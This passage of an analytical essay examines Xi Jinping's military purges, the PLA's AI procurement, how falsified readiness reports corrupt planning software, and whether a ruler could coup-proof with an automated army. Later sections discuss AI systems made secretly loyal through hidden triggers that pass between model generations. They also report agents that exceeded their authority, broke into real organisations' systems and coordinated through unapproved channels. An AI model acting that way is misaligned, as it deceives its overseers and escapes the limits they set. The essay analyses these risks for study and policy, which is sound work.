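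The top of the army has hardly recovered since. The party expelled Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli on 21 September. NPR's *China elevates a military general to the Politburo* (2026) reports that the Central Committee held a four-day meeting, or plenum, at the end of October and promoted Zhang Shengmin to the Politburo, the party's inner leadership. The plenum also confirmed the expulsion of 33 senior figures, 16 of them military, according to El País' *Xi Jinping refuerza la disciplina en el Partido Comunista de China*. ABC Color's *China eleva al Politburó al único militar que permanece junto a Xi* (2026) reports that the communiqué named nobody to fill the five empty seats. Xi has begun to rebuild further down. In August, CNA's *What China’s new PLA leaders reveal about Xi’s unfinished military rebuild* (2026) noted that newly promoted full generals had taken over key commands, while many other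 senior posts seemed to have acting or unconfirmed holders. The government had not announced who now leads the theatre commands, so observers of the plenum had to work it out from the badges on nine officers' uniforms.

The purges have had little effect on the PLA's peacetime work. Lin and colleagues found that Chinese military activity around Taiwan and in the South China Sea increased in 2025. Larger operations may have suffered, however. In 2024 the PLA launched two big exercises around Taiwan, each within three or four days of the event that prompted it. In 2025 it took 19 days to launch one exercise and 12 to launch another, and the first was so hastily organised that the headquarters in charge did not announce its name until the second day. Exercises with Russia fell from 14 to six, and the complex ones involving several services disappeared. Lin and colleagues suspect that the purge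 of the planners caused these problems. Diplomacy could also explain the delays, though it explains poor planning less well.

### Corruption, readiness or loyalty

Analysts disagree about why Xi did this, and the official charges don't settle it. According to The Straits Times' *China expels two top generals from party and military, alleging disloyalty, corruption* (2026), the authorities accused Zhang and Liu of taking exceptionally large sums, neglecting their duties, forming cliques and being disloyal to the party. The state news agency described their political and economic offences as intertwined.

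*Why Is Xi Still Purging His Generals?* (Wuthnow, 2026) tests the competing explanations against the careers of 43 purged officers listed by the Pentagon. If Xi had been breaking up a faction, the officers should have had a common past. Eighteen had some connection to He Weidong, a vice-chairman of the commission who fell in October 2025 and supposedly led a "Fujian clique". But only four had served in the army group where that clique is said to have formed, and the political commissar who had worked beside He as the party's official in the Eastern Theatre Command was not purged. If Xi had been removing everyone who could threaten him, Zhang Youxia would be an obvious target, but few of the 43 had notable links to Zhang.

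Wuthnow concluded from the order of events that readiness for war was the main motive for the purges. Before June 2024, 13 of the 15 officers purged came from the Rocket Force, which holds China's nuclear missiles, or from the department that buys equipment. That month Xi gathered his senior officers and demanded a broader campaign. Of the next 25 purged, 21 came from elsewhere, and 16 were operational commanders, responsible for having their forces ready by 2027, the army's centenary and a deadline Xi has set for modernising it. Inspectors had begun looking for faked exercises as well as bribes.

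Wuthnow thinks Xi showed pragmatism by letting most senior officers keep their jobs. That is difficult to reconcile with the longer list from Lin and colleagues, in which confirmed and potential purges cover about 52 per cent of the PLA's leadership positions. They conclude that corruption charges do not explain the full extent of the campaign. Yang (2026), in *Elite Fragmentation and Anxiety in the PLA*, reads the fall of Zhang and Liu as a clash between Xi and professional officers, and expects Xi to put loyalty before competence when he chooses their successors.

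Fighting corruption and removing rivals may not be as separate as the debate suggests. A general who sells promotions gains both money and officers who owe him their careers, so a leader who wants an honest army and one who fears a rival would investigate the same man. No outsider has shown that anyone was planning a coup, and under Talmadge's theory, a leader in a state with a strong ruling party should have little fear of one. Xi also has not banned large exercises, as dictators who fear coups often do. Of Talmadge's four practices, the purges mostly affect promotion, command and the flow of honest information. Information suffers whatever Xi intended, because an officer who has seen his superiors disappear will be careful about what he reports.

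### Software for officers the leaders do not trust

Emelia Probasco, Sam Bresnick and Cole McFaul, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), connect China's distrust of its officers to its spending on AI. For *China's Military AI Wish List* (2026), they searched the PLA's public procurement notices from 2023 and 2024 and found more than 9,000 related to AI. The buyers wanted software to predict unrest and political tension from news and social media, help commanders plan responses to major events, combine data from satellites, drones and ships to find targets, and control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Most of the contracts were small and ran for three to six months, which suggests they were experiments. The dataset contains no major weapons.

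Many armies are buying decision-support systems, but *China's AI Arsenal* (2026), a Foreign Affairs article by the CSET researchers, argues that the PLA has a particular reason to want them. According to the article, China's leaders do not trust the army's chain of command and worry that a fast-moving war would overwhelm it. Software that anticipates an enemy's moves might help the leaders make up for their commanders' lack of battlefield experience. The article also warns that the PLA may be tempted to use such systems as alternatives to "its weak, inexperienced officer corps", which could lead it to misread foreign signals and make unsound decisions. This is the substitution argument, in which software supplies some of the skill that a ruler's officers lack or that he does not trust them to use.

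The notices are good evidence of what the PLA wants to buy but weaker evidence of why. A buyer specifying a product has no reason to mention that his superiors distrust their officers. The American armed forces are also buying planning and targeting software, without having purged anyone on this scale. Other researchers can't easily check the notices because they are no longer online and CSET chose not to cite them individually.

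The CSET report covers purchases from 2023 and 2024, when only 19 senior officers had officially been purged, and the number of missing generals jumped in 2025. The purges therefore cannot have caused most of these purchases. A long-standing distrust of officers could have caused both the purges and the purchases, or China could have wanted military AI anyway because its planners think the next war will depend on it.

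How much AI would help Xi command the military also depends on whether his officers are weak or disloyal. An inexperienced but loyal commander gains a lot from software that shows him sensible plans. A disloyal one can ignore the plans or use them for his own purposes, unless the software also lets the capital watch him and take decisions out of his hands. Nouwens (2025), in *AI and the PLA’s New Revolution in Military Affairs*, writes that if corruption persists among high-ranking officers, the leadership could turn to AI-enabled command to get round potential disloyalty. She offers this as something to watch for, and reports that PLA researchers themselves expect such command systems only in the distant future.

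The habits that make a leader want such software can also stop him from benefiting from it. Bresnick warns in *China Bets Big on Military AI* that the PLA's centralised decision-making may limit its use of decision-support systems. If software cuts a staff's planning from six hours to ten minutes but the plan then waits five hours for approval in Beijing, the total time falls by a little over half, and the enemy still has more than five hours to act.

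### What the army's newspaper prints

In *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That* (2026), Jaehwan Lim, a political scientist at Aoyama Gakuin University in Tokyo, looked for signs that the PLA was preparing to replace commanders with software. He collected more than 145,000 articles, dated January 2018 to June 2026, from the People's Liberation Army Daily, the newspaper of the Central Military Commission. Using Chinese keywords, he selected about 57,000 that dealt with AI, command or party control, then searched their full text for combinations of phrases. An article counted as affirming human authority if it explicitly placed the final decision, or responsibility for it, with a commander rather than a machine.

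He found 45 such articles in 2018 and 153 in 2025. According to these articles, AI may process information, offer options and save time, but only a human commander can bear the risk and responsibility of war. The argument is made overwhelmingly in military terms, with references to the commander and the battlefield outnumbering references to party leadership by well over 20 to one.

Lim concludes that the army has publicly rejected the substitution argument, and that Xi would be imposing substitution on an institution that insists experienced commanders are irreplaceable. But the newspaper has affirmed the commander's authority more often mainly because it has written more about AI and command. Articles mentioning AI rose from 967 to 2,513 over the same period, and those linking AI to command roughly tripled. Articles affirming the commander's authority rose 3.4 times, so their share of the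 articles on AI and command grew only slightly.

Lim acknowledges other limits. Keyword counts measure how often a phrase appears and cannot replace a close reading. The newspaper prints nothing without authorisation, so readers can't learn from it what officers privately believe. He also grants that defending the commander's prerogatives in military language may be a way to protect the officer corps from political interference.

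That authorisation complicates his conclusion. The newspaper belongs to the commission that Xi chairs, so its line on human command may be Xi's own, meant to reassure officers while he buys the software. That line also conflicts less with the procurement notices than Lim suggests. The notices request software that sorts data and drafts options, which the newspaper's writers accept. The articles would still be accurate if a commander formally kept final authority while software did nearly all the analysis behind the decisions.

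### From a frightened officer to a confident machine

The more valuable part of Lim's study concerns how officers' fear affects the data. An officer whose brigade is not ready for war has to report it or hide it, and a purge gives him more reason to hide it. Talmadge describes the same problem in armies without computers. Yang expects Chinese officers to censor themselves and send distorted information to their superiors. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *AI Dependence and Political Blind Spots Undermine Beijing’s War Strategy* (2025) claims that subordinates already filter intelligence to suit the leadership.

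False reports then enter the databases on readiness, supplies and personnel that planning software uses. Suppose a headquarters wants to know how many of its 20 brigades could take part in a landing next month. Twelve are ready, and their commanders say so. The commanders of two others admit that their brigades are not ready, but the remaining six falsely report that theirs are. The database shows 18 ready brigades, so the software plans an operation for 18 when only 12 are ready.

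Fear pushes officers' mistakes in the same direction. Honest mistakes would roughly average out, because some officers would rate their brigades too low and others too high. Collecting more of these biased reports gives the software a more precise figure that is just as wrong. The reports also agree with each other, so a program that checks for consistency will rate them as more reliable.

The system can also learn from the false data. China lacks recent combat experience, so its developers have to rely heavily on exercises and simulations. If units understate the time they need to load a ship, a model trained on their records will predict that any brigade can load that fast, including those that reported honestly. An experienced chief of staff might know which commanders exaggerate and discount their reports, but the purges have removed many officers with that experience. The commander of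 an unready brigade cannot easily correct the plan when he receives it, because he would have to admit that he lied.

Something similar happened in China without any software. During the Great Leap Forward, the economic campaign of 1958 to 1962, local officials who feared seeming disloyal greatly exaggerated their harvests. The state took grain on the basis of those figures, so people would have starved even if the planners had made no arithmetic errors. Yang attributes the famine to earlier political campaigns that had silenced dissent.

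Lim has good evidence that the leadership knows about the false reports. In late 2025 the commission issued disciplinary regulations that bar units from faking combat readiness or training results. The newspaper also ran 77 articles in 2025 that discussed the quality of AI's data, up from nine in 2018. Its writers describe systems that score well in tests but perform badly in use, and systems that would fire at secondary targets because the training examples were skewed. Yet in several searches, Lim found no article that linked officers' fear of punishment to bad data for military AI.

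The writers may not have seen the connection, or editors may be unwilling to print it because it would mean blaming Xi's campaign. Lim says that open sources can't settle which is true, and argues that an army can't work on a problem in print if it can't name it there. The army might still study the problem in classified work. Officers and engineers do publish criticism elsewhere. CSET's *China’s Military AI Roadblocks* drew on 59 Chinese journal articles from 2020 to 2022 about the obstacles to military AI, though these appeared before the recent purges.

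Lim's mechanism has two possible remedies. One is to punish lying as well as failure, which the new regulations do. Its effect depends on the odds of getting caught. If a commander would lose three years' seniority for admitting that his brigade is unready and ten for a proven lie, he does better to lie whenever the chance of discovery is below 30 per cent. If he would lose nine years for the admission, because his superiors treat it as disloyalty, he does better to be honest only when the chance of discovery is above 90 per cent. A leader who punishes bad news harshly therefore needs very thorough inspectors to deter lying.

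The other remedy is to have the software check reports against data that officers do not write, such as fuel consumption, engine hours and satellite images of the army's own bases. This could expose many lies, which alone would make it valuable to a ruler. Some officers would burn fuel to make their units look active. Someone would also have to tell the leader that the software rated his army unready, and a supplier whose software kept producing that result might worry about losing the next contract.

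Lim acknowledges that the problem largely does not affect systems that rely mainly on sensors. Software that looks for submarines in sonar recordings, or for ships in satellite images, does not depend on an officer's readiness report. Much of what CSET found the PLA wants is software like this, so the purges could make the PLA's readiness figures unreliable while barely affecting its ability to find American ships.

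Even these systems depend on honest people. Engineers label the training images and report the test results, and somebody compiles the inventory from which the software assigns a missile after finding a ship. Wuthnow mentions the well-known but unproven rumour that some of the Rocket Force's missiles were filled with water. If it were true, even perfect targeting data would not have made those missiles work.

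The damage is therefore greatest in software that assesses the army's condition and proposes how to use the army. A leader who had lost faith in his generals would also want this kind of software most.

### Whether better machines need less judgement

In *Prediction and Judgment* (International Security, 2022), the economist Avi Goldfarb and the political scientist Jon Lindsay argue more generally that armies with AI will depend more on people with good judgement, and on institutions that produce reliable data and agree on their aims. They treat AI as an easy way to make predictions, by which they mean filling in missing information, such as whether a shape in an image is a missile launcher. A decision also requires data and judgement, which they define as deciding what matters and how much. When prediction becomes easier, data and judgement become more valuable, as cheap printers increase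 the demand for paper.

A simple calculation separates prediction from judgement. Suppose software estimates a probability *p* that a vehicle is an enemy launcher. Destroying a launcher is worth *B* to the commander, and destroying a civilian vehicle by mistake costs him *C*. He should fire if

*p* > *C*/(*B*+*C*)

If a commander thinks a mistake is nine times as bad as a success is good, he should fire only when the probability of success, *p*, is above 0.9. If he thinks they matter equally, the threshold is 0.5. Better software improves *p*, but somebody still has to decide how bad a mistake is.

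Goldfarb and Lindsay sort tasks by the quality of the data and the difficulty of the judgement. This table applies their scheme to cases from the Gulf and China.

| | Clear judgement | Difficult judgement |
|---|---|---|
| **Good data** | Machines can do the task: a Patriot battery shooting at a ballistic missile | People and machines share it: choosing which of many located ships to attack first |
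| **Poor data** | Automation is premature: allotting brigades to a landing from false readiness reports | People have to decide: whether a landing on Taiwan is worth the risk |

On this view, the AI Xi is buying would make experienced officers and honest reporting more valuable, so he was wrong to dismiss many of those officers and make honesty more dangerous.

One could object that the scheme reflects the technology of 2022. Large language models now summarise reports, draft plans and weigh options, tasks that then seemed to require human judgement. If systems keep improving, an army might need a few people to set its aims and hardly anyone to interpret them. Better systems might also need less reported data. Programs have learned to play chess and Go better than any human by playing only against themselves. According to Nouwens, the PLA wants AI-enabled simulations partly to produce training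 data for an eventual "command brain", as well as to train soldiers who have never fought.

The objection is strong for tasks with a simple aim and known rules. Gulf air-defence crews needed far less judgement in 2026 than fighter controllers would have needed, and better software may extend that to other tasks. The objection is weaker for war as a whole. Chess programs can teach themselves because the rules are complete and the program has the position of every piece. Simulating a war over Taiwan requires figures for how fast Chinese brigades load ships, how many missiles work and how long crews keep fighting. Developers would take many of these figures from the army's own records, and running more simulations would not correct a false figure used in all of them. Better general reasoning would help a system identify implausible figures, but it would not supply the true ones.

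Goldfarb and Lindsay's argument is less convincing about how many people need judgement. It requires someone to decide what matters, and one man can do that for an entire army if its machines and officers apply his priorities faithfully. Xi may see himself in that role. Lim thinks Xi may be leaving the commission empty partly because he regards it as increasingly ceremonial, now that operational authority runs through him and his personal staff. Such an army would need far fewer officers with good judgement, and the quality of its decisions would depend on one man's priorities and the accuracy of the information that reached him.

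October's plenum fits that reading, since Lim had noted in August that a single plenum could refill the commission. But Xi may be waiting for the party congress in the second half of 2027, which will choose new leaders. Public evidence does not show that any Chinese headquarters has handed an officer's decisions to software.

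## A fully automated force that obeys one ruler

No army has replaced most of its soldiers with machines, but a few operations suggest how one might fight. In December 2024 a brigade of Ukraine's National Guard attacked Russian positions near the town of Lyptsi with drones and armed ground vehicles, which soldiers steered from elsewhere. *War by Other Means* (Severini 2026) reports that the machines overran the positions, cleared mines and set up a defensive perimeter with no Ukrainians on the battlefield. Vision of Humanity, the website of the Global Peace Index, reports that Russia has fielded drones that identify targets without an operator, and that one person controlled more than 200 autonomous drones in a demonstration.

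If this continued until machines did most of a country's fighting and obeyed only its ruler, he would seem to have an army that fights well and will not try to replace him, something coup-proofing rulers have lacked. Writers have debated this prospect for about ten years.

### From fewer soldiers to none

Early versions of the argument were about repression. Heather Roff, who studies the ethics of military robots, made one in March 2016 on Duck of Minerva, a blog about international politics. She started from the theory that a leader survives by rewarding a "winning coalition", the people whose support keeps him in office. He has to reward the people who carry out his repression, because he is in danger if they become dissatisfied. Roff argued that autonomous weapons linked to surveillance would not need rewards, so he could stop rewarding many of his supporters and control them through fear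 instead. She accepted that this sounded like science fiction and that leaders also depend on large bureaucracies. But she argued that every system of terror so far has relied on people, so past cases are a poor guide to one that does not.

That December, Horowitz, Kreps and Fuhrmann (2016), in *Drone Proliferation Matters, But Not For the Reasons You Think*, made the narrower claim that the remote-controlled drones that already existed left a ruler with far fewer people to persuade. Attempts at repression have often failed because large numbers of troops would not fire on their fellow citizens, but a ruler can run drones from a few central sites, supervised by his most loyal people. The paper quotes Robert Work, then the US deputy defence secretary, who expected regimes that distrust their people to "naturally gravitate towards totally automated solutions".

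They expected much less from drones in wars between states. *Separating Fact from Fiction in the Debate over Drone Proliferation*, the longer article behind the piece, argued that drones would rarely win wars because air defences could shoot them down. Azerbaijan's victory in 2020 is evidence against this, although Azerbaijan had to destroy the air defences first. To escape the trade-off, a ruler needs a force that can beat a foreign army as well as suppress protests.

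Horowitz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, extended the argument to war in a single sentence, writing that autocracies find it inherently attractive to hand some military decisions to algorithms because they do not trust their people.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe this scenario most fully in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). They wrote it as a warning, mainly to democracies, about AI that surpasses the best human experts at designing weapons, planning and hacking, and that can control robots able to replace soldiers. At present even a dictator depends on other people, who can refuse his orders. A head of state could insist that military robots obey him because he is the commander-in-chief. In a crisis, engineers might deploy the robots without settling what they should do when his orders break the law.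 The robots could then carry out orders that soldiers would have refused.

A ruler would not need to automate his whole army. In Filan's interview, *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson relies on the political scientist Naunihal Singh's account of how coups work. Each officer wants to end up on the winning side, so plotters have to convince the others that they have already won. Davidson thinks a tenth of the forces could be enough for a coup if the rest did nothing. The same reasoning applies to defending a sitting ruler. If officers believe that a small automated guard will certainly fight for him, they cannot hope that the palace will fall without resistance, and fewer of them will join a plot.

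### What the machines would have to be like

The argument assumes that machines need no pay or persuasion, that they cannot conspire unless someone makes them do so, and that they can become competent without gaining political influence.

Robots need no wages, but they cost money to run. Forethought cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to run and might cost less than $1 after mass production. Even at $1 an hour, a robot on guard day and night would cost about $720 a month, as much as eighteen Syrian conscripts paid $40 a month each. A ruler might think that worth paying for a guard that will not desert. The people who support the machines still need wages and reasons to be loyal, and Russia's drone detachments have about ten people for every flying team. Software can replace the pilots, but mechanics and armourers will be needed until robots can do their work too,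 which is one reason Forethought's scenario requires AI far beyond what existed in 2025.

The claim that machines cannot conspire is sound for the weapons armies use now. Officers plot because they have ambitions and grievances and can look for colleagues who share them. The software in a missile battery matches radar tracks to launchers and has no ambitions or grievances. The claim is less safe for more general AI systems, which can make plans and exchange messages.

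The claim about political weight matters most for the trade-off. A general who wins battles gains followers who might help him take power, including officers who owe him their promotions, but a drone gains none. In McMahon and Slantchev's model a general rebels because he would enjoy ruling, and in Paine's an army stands aside because it expects to do well under the next regime. Neither motive applies to a machine. The ruler could therefore let his machines train together in large exercises, share information freely and act at once on what they find, which he would forbid officers he distrusted to do.

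It is disputed whether such a force would be competent enough to replace soldiers. *Ghost in the Machine* (2025), an article in the Texas National Security Review, argues that when two technologically equal sides fight for survival, each escalates until only large numbers of people can decide the outcome. The war in Ukraine fits this so far, since Russia has needed infantry to take ground even where it had its best drone units. If the article is right, a ruler with a small automated army would have to raise a mass army during his most dangerous war, from a population he had spent years learning not to depend on. But the article's evidence is historical, and Roff's reply applies here too, because no past army had machines that could do an infantryman's job.

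### A toy model

A small model can show how much a ruler might gain from such machines. It is invented for illustration, and its numbers are not estimates for any real country. Let *c* be the army's competence, from 0 to 1. The risk of a coup rises with competence and is α when *c* is 1. The risk of defeat by a foreign enemy falls with competence and is β when *c* is 0. If the ruler has to escape both dangers to survive, his chance is

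*S* = (1 − α*c*)(1 − β(1 − *c*))

The first bracket is his chance of avoiding a coup and the second his chance of avoiding defeat. Setting the slope of *S* to zero gives the level of competence that suits him best:

*c* = 1/(2α) − (1 − β)/(2β)

If the formula gives more than 1, the ruler wants the best army he can have. Suppose α is 0.8 and β is 0.6, so both dangers are serious. His best choice is then a poor army, with *c* at about 0.29, and his probability of survival is about 0.44. Now suppose automation halves α to 0.4, because machines have replaced many officers who could have joined a plot.

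| | Competence *c* | Coup risk | Defeat risk | Survival *S* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soldiers (α = 0.8) | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| Half the coup risk, same competence | 0.29 | 0.12 | 0.43 | 0.51 |
| Half the coup risk, best competence | 0.92 | 0.37 | 0.05 | 0.60 |

Less than half of the ruler's gain comes from the lower coup risk he would face if he kept his army as it was. The rest comes from making the army much better. This raises the risk of a coup from the 0.23 he started with to 0.37, which he accepts because defeat becomes so much less likely. Automation therefore makes coups more likely in such a country, even though it works as the ruler hoped.

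The model still leaves out anything that could go wrong with the machines. Let *k* be the chance that somebody seizes or disables them, or that they do not do what the ruler wants. His chance of survival becomes (1 − *k*) × *S*, and the whole gain disappears when *k* reaches about 0.27. Four separate weaknesses, each with a 7.5 per cent chance of causing such a failure, would be enough. If automation completely removed the risk of a coup by soldiers, he could tolerate a *k* of up to about 0.56, but he would then have no soldiers to fall back on.

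So far *k* has been a fixed number, which may understate the risk, since a more competent force is also more worth stealing. If *k* were 0.4 × *c*, the ruler would again have a reason to limit his army's competence. His best choice would be a competence of about 0.39, which would give him about a 0.45 chance of survival, hardly better than the 0.44 he had with soldiers. Since *k* is only about 0.16 at that competence, the gain disappears mostly because he again avoids building a good army.

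### The people who can give the orders

The most obvious way for a ruler to lose control of an automated force is through the people with command access, because they gain the power that generals had.

A fully automated force would have far fewer administrators than a conventional force has officers, but a plot would also need far fewer people. Much of coup-proofing works by forcing plotters to talk to one another. Suppose a colonel needs three other colonels for a coup, and each has a 20 per cent chance of reporting him when approached. The chance that at least one reports him is about half. An administrator who can redirect the whole force alone does not need to recruit anyone, so there is no approach for an informer to report.

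A reader's comment below Roff's post replies that remote operators would be fewer than soldiers and less willing to risk their lives in a fight, and that the ruler's men could supervise them closely through digital records. They would also work in a small number of places, where a few armed loyalists could control many unarmed operators. This argument is convincing for pilots but less so for programmers, because an armed guard cannot tell whether a change to the software is treason.

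An automated force could log every command with its time and sender, whereas conversations between colonels leave a record only if a microphone or an informer is present. But somebody has to read and understand the log, and the ruler would depend on that person much as earlier rulers depended on their security chiefs. An administrator who can alter the software may be able to alter the log too, unless separate people keep a copy. The log is most useful against plots that involve giving preparatory orders through the system. If the first suspicious order is the one that sends the machines to the palace, the ruler will learn of it at about the time they arrive.

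Forethought proposes that large groups of autonomous weapons should act only on orders that several people have approved. The rule is meant to stop a leader from misusing the weapons, but it would also protect a leader from someone trying to steal control of them. Suppose any three of five trustees can approve an order, and each trustee has a 10 per cent chance of being disloyal. If they decide independently, the chance that three or more are disloyal is under 1 per cent. But plotters coordinate, and they would know that they need only three trustees to turn the army on the ruler.

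He could also require his own approval for every order, but then the force could not act when he was unconscious or out of contact. Hafez al-Assad was in that position after his heart attack in 1983, and he kept power partly because other men could give orders on his behalf. Even loyal trustees may be hard to reach in an emergency. If each of the five has a 30 per cent chance of being out of reach, there is about a 16 per cent chance that fewer than three can be reached.

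Forethought also suggests giving many officers a small group of machines each, so that senior commanders can direct the force only through human subordinates. This is a sensible protection for a democracy, but it would bring back the officer corps that a ruler afraid of his officers was trying to get rid of.

The engineers also have to decide whether the machines obey a person or an office. If they obey one named man, nobody can command them after he dies, and his enemies have a strong reason to kill him. If they obey whoever is president, a rival who gets himself recognised as president gains control of the whole army at once, without winning over any of its brigades. In a disputed succession, the software would have to decide which claimant is legitimate. Forethought considers letting a committee decide such cases, but points out that the committee could use that power to stage a coup.

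International rules offer little protection against such a force. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that the parties to a United Nations treaty on conventional weapons have affirmed that autonomous weapons must work within a responsible chain of human command. That requirement sets no minimum number of people, so a chain running directly from one ruler to ten thousand machines might well meet it. Stricter rules do not seem close. *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, published by the Canadian research institute CIGI, reports that China, Israel, Russia and the United States refused to sign a joint declaration at a 2026 summit on military AI.

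### The companies that build the force

Severini agrees that mutiny and desertion disappear once robots do the fighting, but argues that the power citizens lose passes to companies rather than to the state. During the recent war with Iran, SpaceX and the Pentagon haggled over the subscription needed to control unmanned munitions, and the cost of each drone doubled. Google withdrew from Project Maven, an American programme for analysing drone video, after its employees protested in 2018. The AI company Anthropic has fought a legal dispute with the Pentagon over the use of its software in autonomous weapons.

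If American firms can bargain like this with their own government, a small foreign customer has less leverage, as Bashar al-Assad found with his Russian-controlled jets. A force can also depend on foreign parts. According to Vision of Humanity, the Russian V2U attack drone identifies its targets with a chip from Nvidia, an American company.

Severini thinks a state cannot end its dependence on a company by seizing it, as is usually suggested, because such firms are valuable for their ability to keep improving the product, and the people who do that would leave. An autocrat can stop engineers from leaving the country, but he will find it harder to make them inventive. A better reassurance for the ruler is that most suppliers want to be paid, and a foreign government that sells him his army usually prefers him to the alternatives. If a supplier refused updates, he would also weaken only over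 months, which would give him time to find another. The danger is much greater if the supplier can switch the machines off remotely, since a foreign government could then decide the outcome of a coup by doing so while it was under way.

In his interview with Filan, Davidson gives two reasons why arms makers have not so far used their own products to take power in the countries that buy them. State-trained soldiers had to operate the weapons, and several companies would have had to collude. Autonomous weapons remove the first obstacle, and the second would disappear if one company's AI designed most of the weapons. A ruler could lower the risk by buying from a relative's firm, as Erdoğan does from Baykar, but that would limit him to the talent in his family.

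### One fault in every unit

A supplier, or one programmer working for him, could also build in a loyalty that nobody else knows about. Forethought describes how a company's chief executive could replace his engineers with AI systems that obey him, then tell those systems to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. Each generation would pass the loyalty on to its successor. By the time an army buys weapons designed by the latest generation, he may be the only person who knows about the loyalty. The weapons would pass their tests and follow orders normally until he gave the signal.

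Researchers have already trained AI models that hide an objective until a trigger appears, but Forethought judged in 2025 that such deception was still basic and easy to discover. It expects both hiding and detection to improve and cannot tell which will be ahead. Auditors with full access to a model's training data and code have a reasonable chance of finding a hidden objective, but a ruler who buys a foreign system without that access, or whose own experts are years behind the seller's, has to trust the seller.

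Ordinary software flaws can be as dangerous as planted loyalties. Soldiers differ from one another, so a bribe or rumour that works on one battalion may fail on the next. But ten thousand machines running the same program share its flaws, and an enemy who finds one may be able to exploit it in all of them at once. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) point out in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that a cyber-attack on an automated force might give the attacker control of it. Bombing a force's headquarters, as happened to Iraq in 1991, can disrupt its command but does not transfer that command to the attacker.

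Forethought recommends buying from several independent suppliers. Suppose each supplier has a 10 per cent chance of having a fatal flaw in its software. With one supplier, the ruler has a 10 per cent chance of losing the whole force. With three suppliers that each provide a third of the force, the chance of losing at least two-thirds falls to about 3 per cent, but the chance of losing at least one-third rises to about 27 per cent. Whether that is safer for the ruler depends on what the other machines do. If they are set to stop and wait when orders conflict, a third of the force may be enough for a coup.

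Diversity protects the ruler only if the remaining machines fight the stolen ones. This is counterbalancing, and it works for the reason De Bruin found in human armies, where coups fail because some soldiers resist. But machines from rival suppliers also have to find targets together and avoid shooting each other, and suppliers who distrust one another may be unwilling to share the data this requires. Forethought's other precautions, such as separate teams for each stage of development and independent auditors, resemble the divided commands and overlapping security agencies of ordinary coup-proofing. They would probably weaken the force less in battle, because most of the friction comes during development. But they would slow improvements, and in the war in Ukraine the side that updates its software faster has had an advantage.

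### Machines that go beyond their orders

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading AI companies, disclosed that some of their AI agents had exceeded their authority. An agent is a program that works towards a goal through many steps on a computer with little supervision. In several cases, agents in security tests broke into the systems of real organisations, and in one of these cases many agents cooperated through an unapproved channel.

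These incidents do not mean that armed drones are about to mutiny. The agents were working on computers, often in tests of their hacking ability, and some got out because people had set the limits up badly. They seem to have been pursuing their assigned tasks by forbidden means, and none was trying to overthrow anybody. The guidance software in a missile or an attack drone does one narrow job and could not carry out a plan to overthrow a ruler.

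The disclosures matter more for the hypothetical force, because a ruler who wanted to replace officers as well as gunners would need systems that can plan. They weaken the assumption that machines cannot conspire unless somebody makes them, since these agents cooperated in ways their developers had not intended. They also suggest that obedience to one man would not be enough to protect him. If a ruler ordered his machines to keep the road to his palace clear by any means, they might disarm his bodyguards for standing on it with weapons. He would then be defenceless even though the machines had obeyed him.

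As Davidson says in the interview, the worrying case is a ruler who wrongly believes that his machines are loyal. A ruler who knew they were unreliable would not give them control of his army. Coup-proofing rulers are badly placed to avoid that mistake because the engineers who test the force depend on them for their careers. Those engineers have reason to hide its faults, much like the Chinese officers who report that unready brigades are ready. OpenAI and Anthropic failed to prevent such incidents despite having skilled staff and strong commercial reasons to do so. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (Veitch, 2025) argues that authoritarian states are as likely as democracies to lose control of autonomous AI. Veitch supports this mainly by analogy with market crashes and drifting pollution, which no government can keep out by decree. The analogy is imperfect for weapons, since a ruler can choose not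 to deploy them.

A fully obedient force would also carry out mistaken orders. MacAskill and Moorhouse recall the Soviet officer Vasily Arkhipov, who in 1962 persuaded his submarine captain not to fire a nuclear torpedo after the captain wrongly concluded that war had begun. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) asks whether military AI can leave room for this kind of disobedience. The question is awkward for the ruler too. Anwar Sadat's generals argued with him before the attack of 14 October 1973 and got it delayed by a day, whereas obedient machines would have attacked at once. Engineers could train machines to refuse disastrous orders, but the machines could then refuse the ruler, who would have to trust the engineers' idea of a disaster.

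### An army that can see its replacement coming

To automate his force, a ruler must first get rid of his existing army, and its officers will notice. No army has faced wholesale replacement by machines, so the evidence is indirect, but the officers would have the same reason to strike first that Prigozhin had in 2023.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a general values ruling the country at 1, death or prison at 0, his present post at 0.5 and an enforced retirement at 0.1. A coup would succeed 40 per cent of the time, so it is worth 0.4 to him. While his post is secure he stays loyal, because 0.5 is more than 0.4. If he thinks there is a chance *q* that machines will replace him, loyalty is worth

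0.5(1 − *q*) + 0.1*q*

This falls below 0.4 once *q* exceeds a quarter. He does not have to be sure he will lose his job, and he may act years before the machines are ready.

The ruler could offer him a retirement worth more than 0.4, which would remove his motive. But the general will have no power to enforce that promise once his troops have gone, so a clever one will discount it. Rulers who have purged officers before, or who have let wartime heroes lose their posts as Saddam Hussein did after 1988, will find it especially hard to be believed.

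Officers can also resist more quietly, because they write the requirements for new equipment, run the trials and report the results. Horowitz's 2018 article describes such resistance in the United States, where there is no risk of a coup. The Air Force, which fighter pilots dominate, was relatively hesitant to invest in unmanned aircraft. The American military also failed to fund the X-47B, a drone that could take off from a carrier and land on it without a pilot. Project Maven met less resistance inside the armed forces because it sorted video for analysts and threatened nobody's route to high command. These examples are weak evidence about coups because the pilots were protecting their careers, not plotting to seize power, but they do suggest that officers will more readily accept automation that doesn't threaten their careers.

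A careful ruler could use that by beginning with logistics, air defence and video analysis, which officers tend to welcome, and leaving the tank brigades until last. But the tank brigades are the units he fears. He could instead build up the machines inside his presidential guard, where the army has no say. The army would then see a new parallel force growing, which De Bruin warns can itself provoke a coup. He could also wait for a long war, when coups are rarer and losses make machines welcome, or for the months after a failed coup. All these routes take years, and for much of that time officers would have a motive to move against him while the machines could not yet defend him.

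Even a few automated units change the risk of a coup, because whoever controls the first ones near the capital may be able to seize it. During the changeover, that could easily be an army officer, because soldiers will run the early units until the ruler has trained somebody else.

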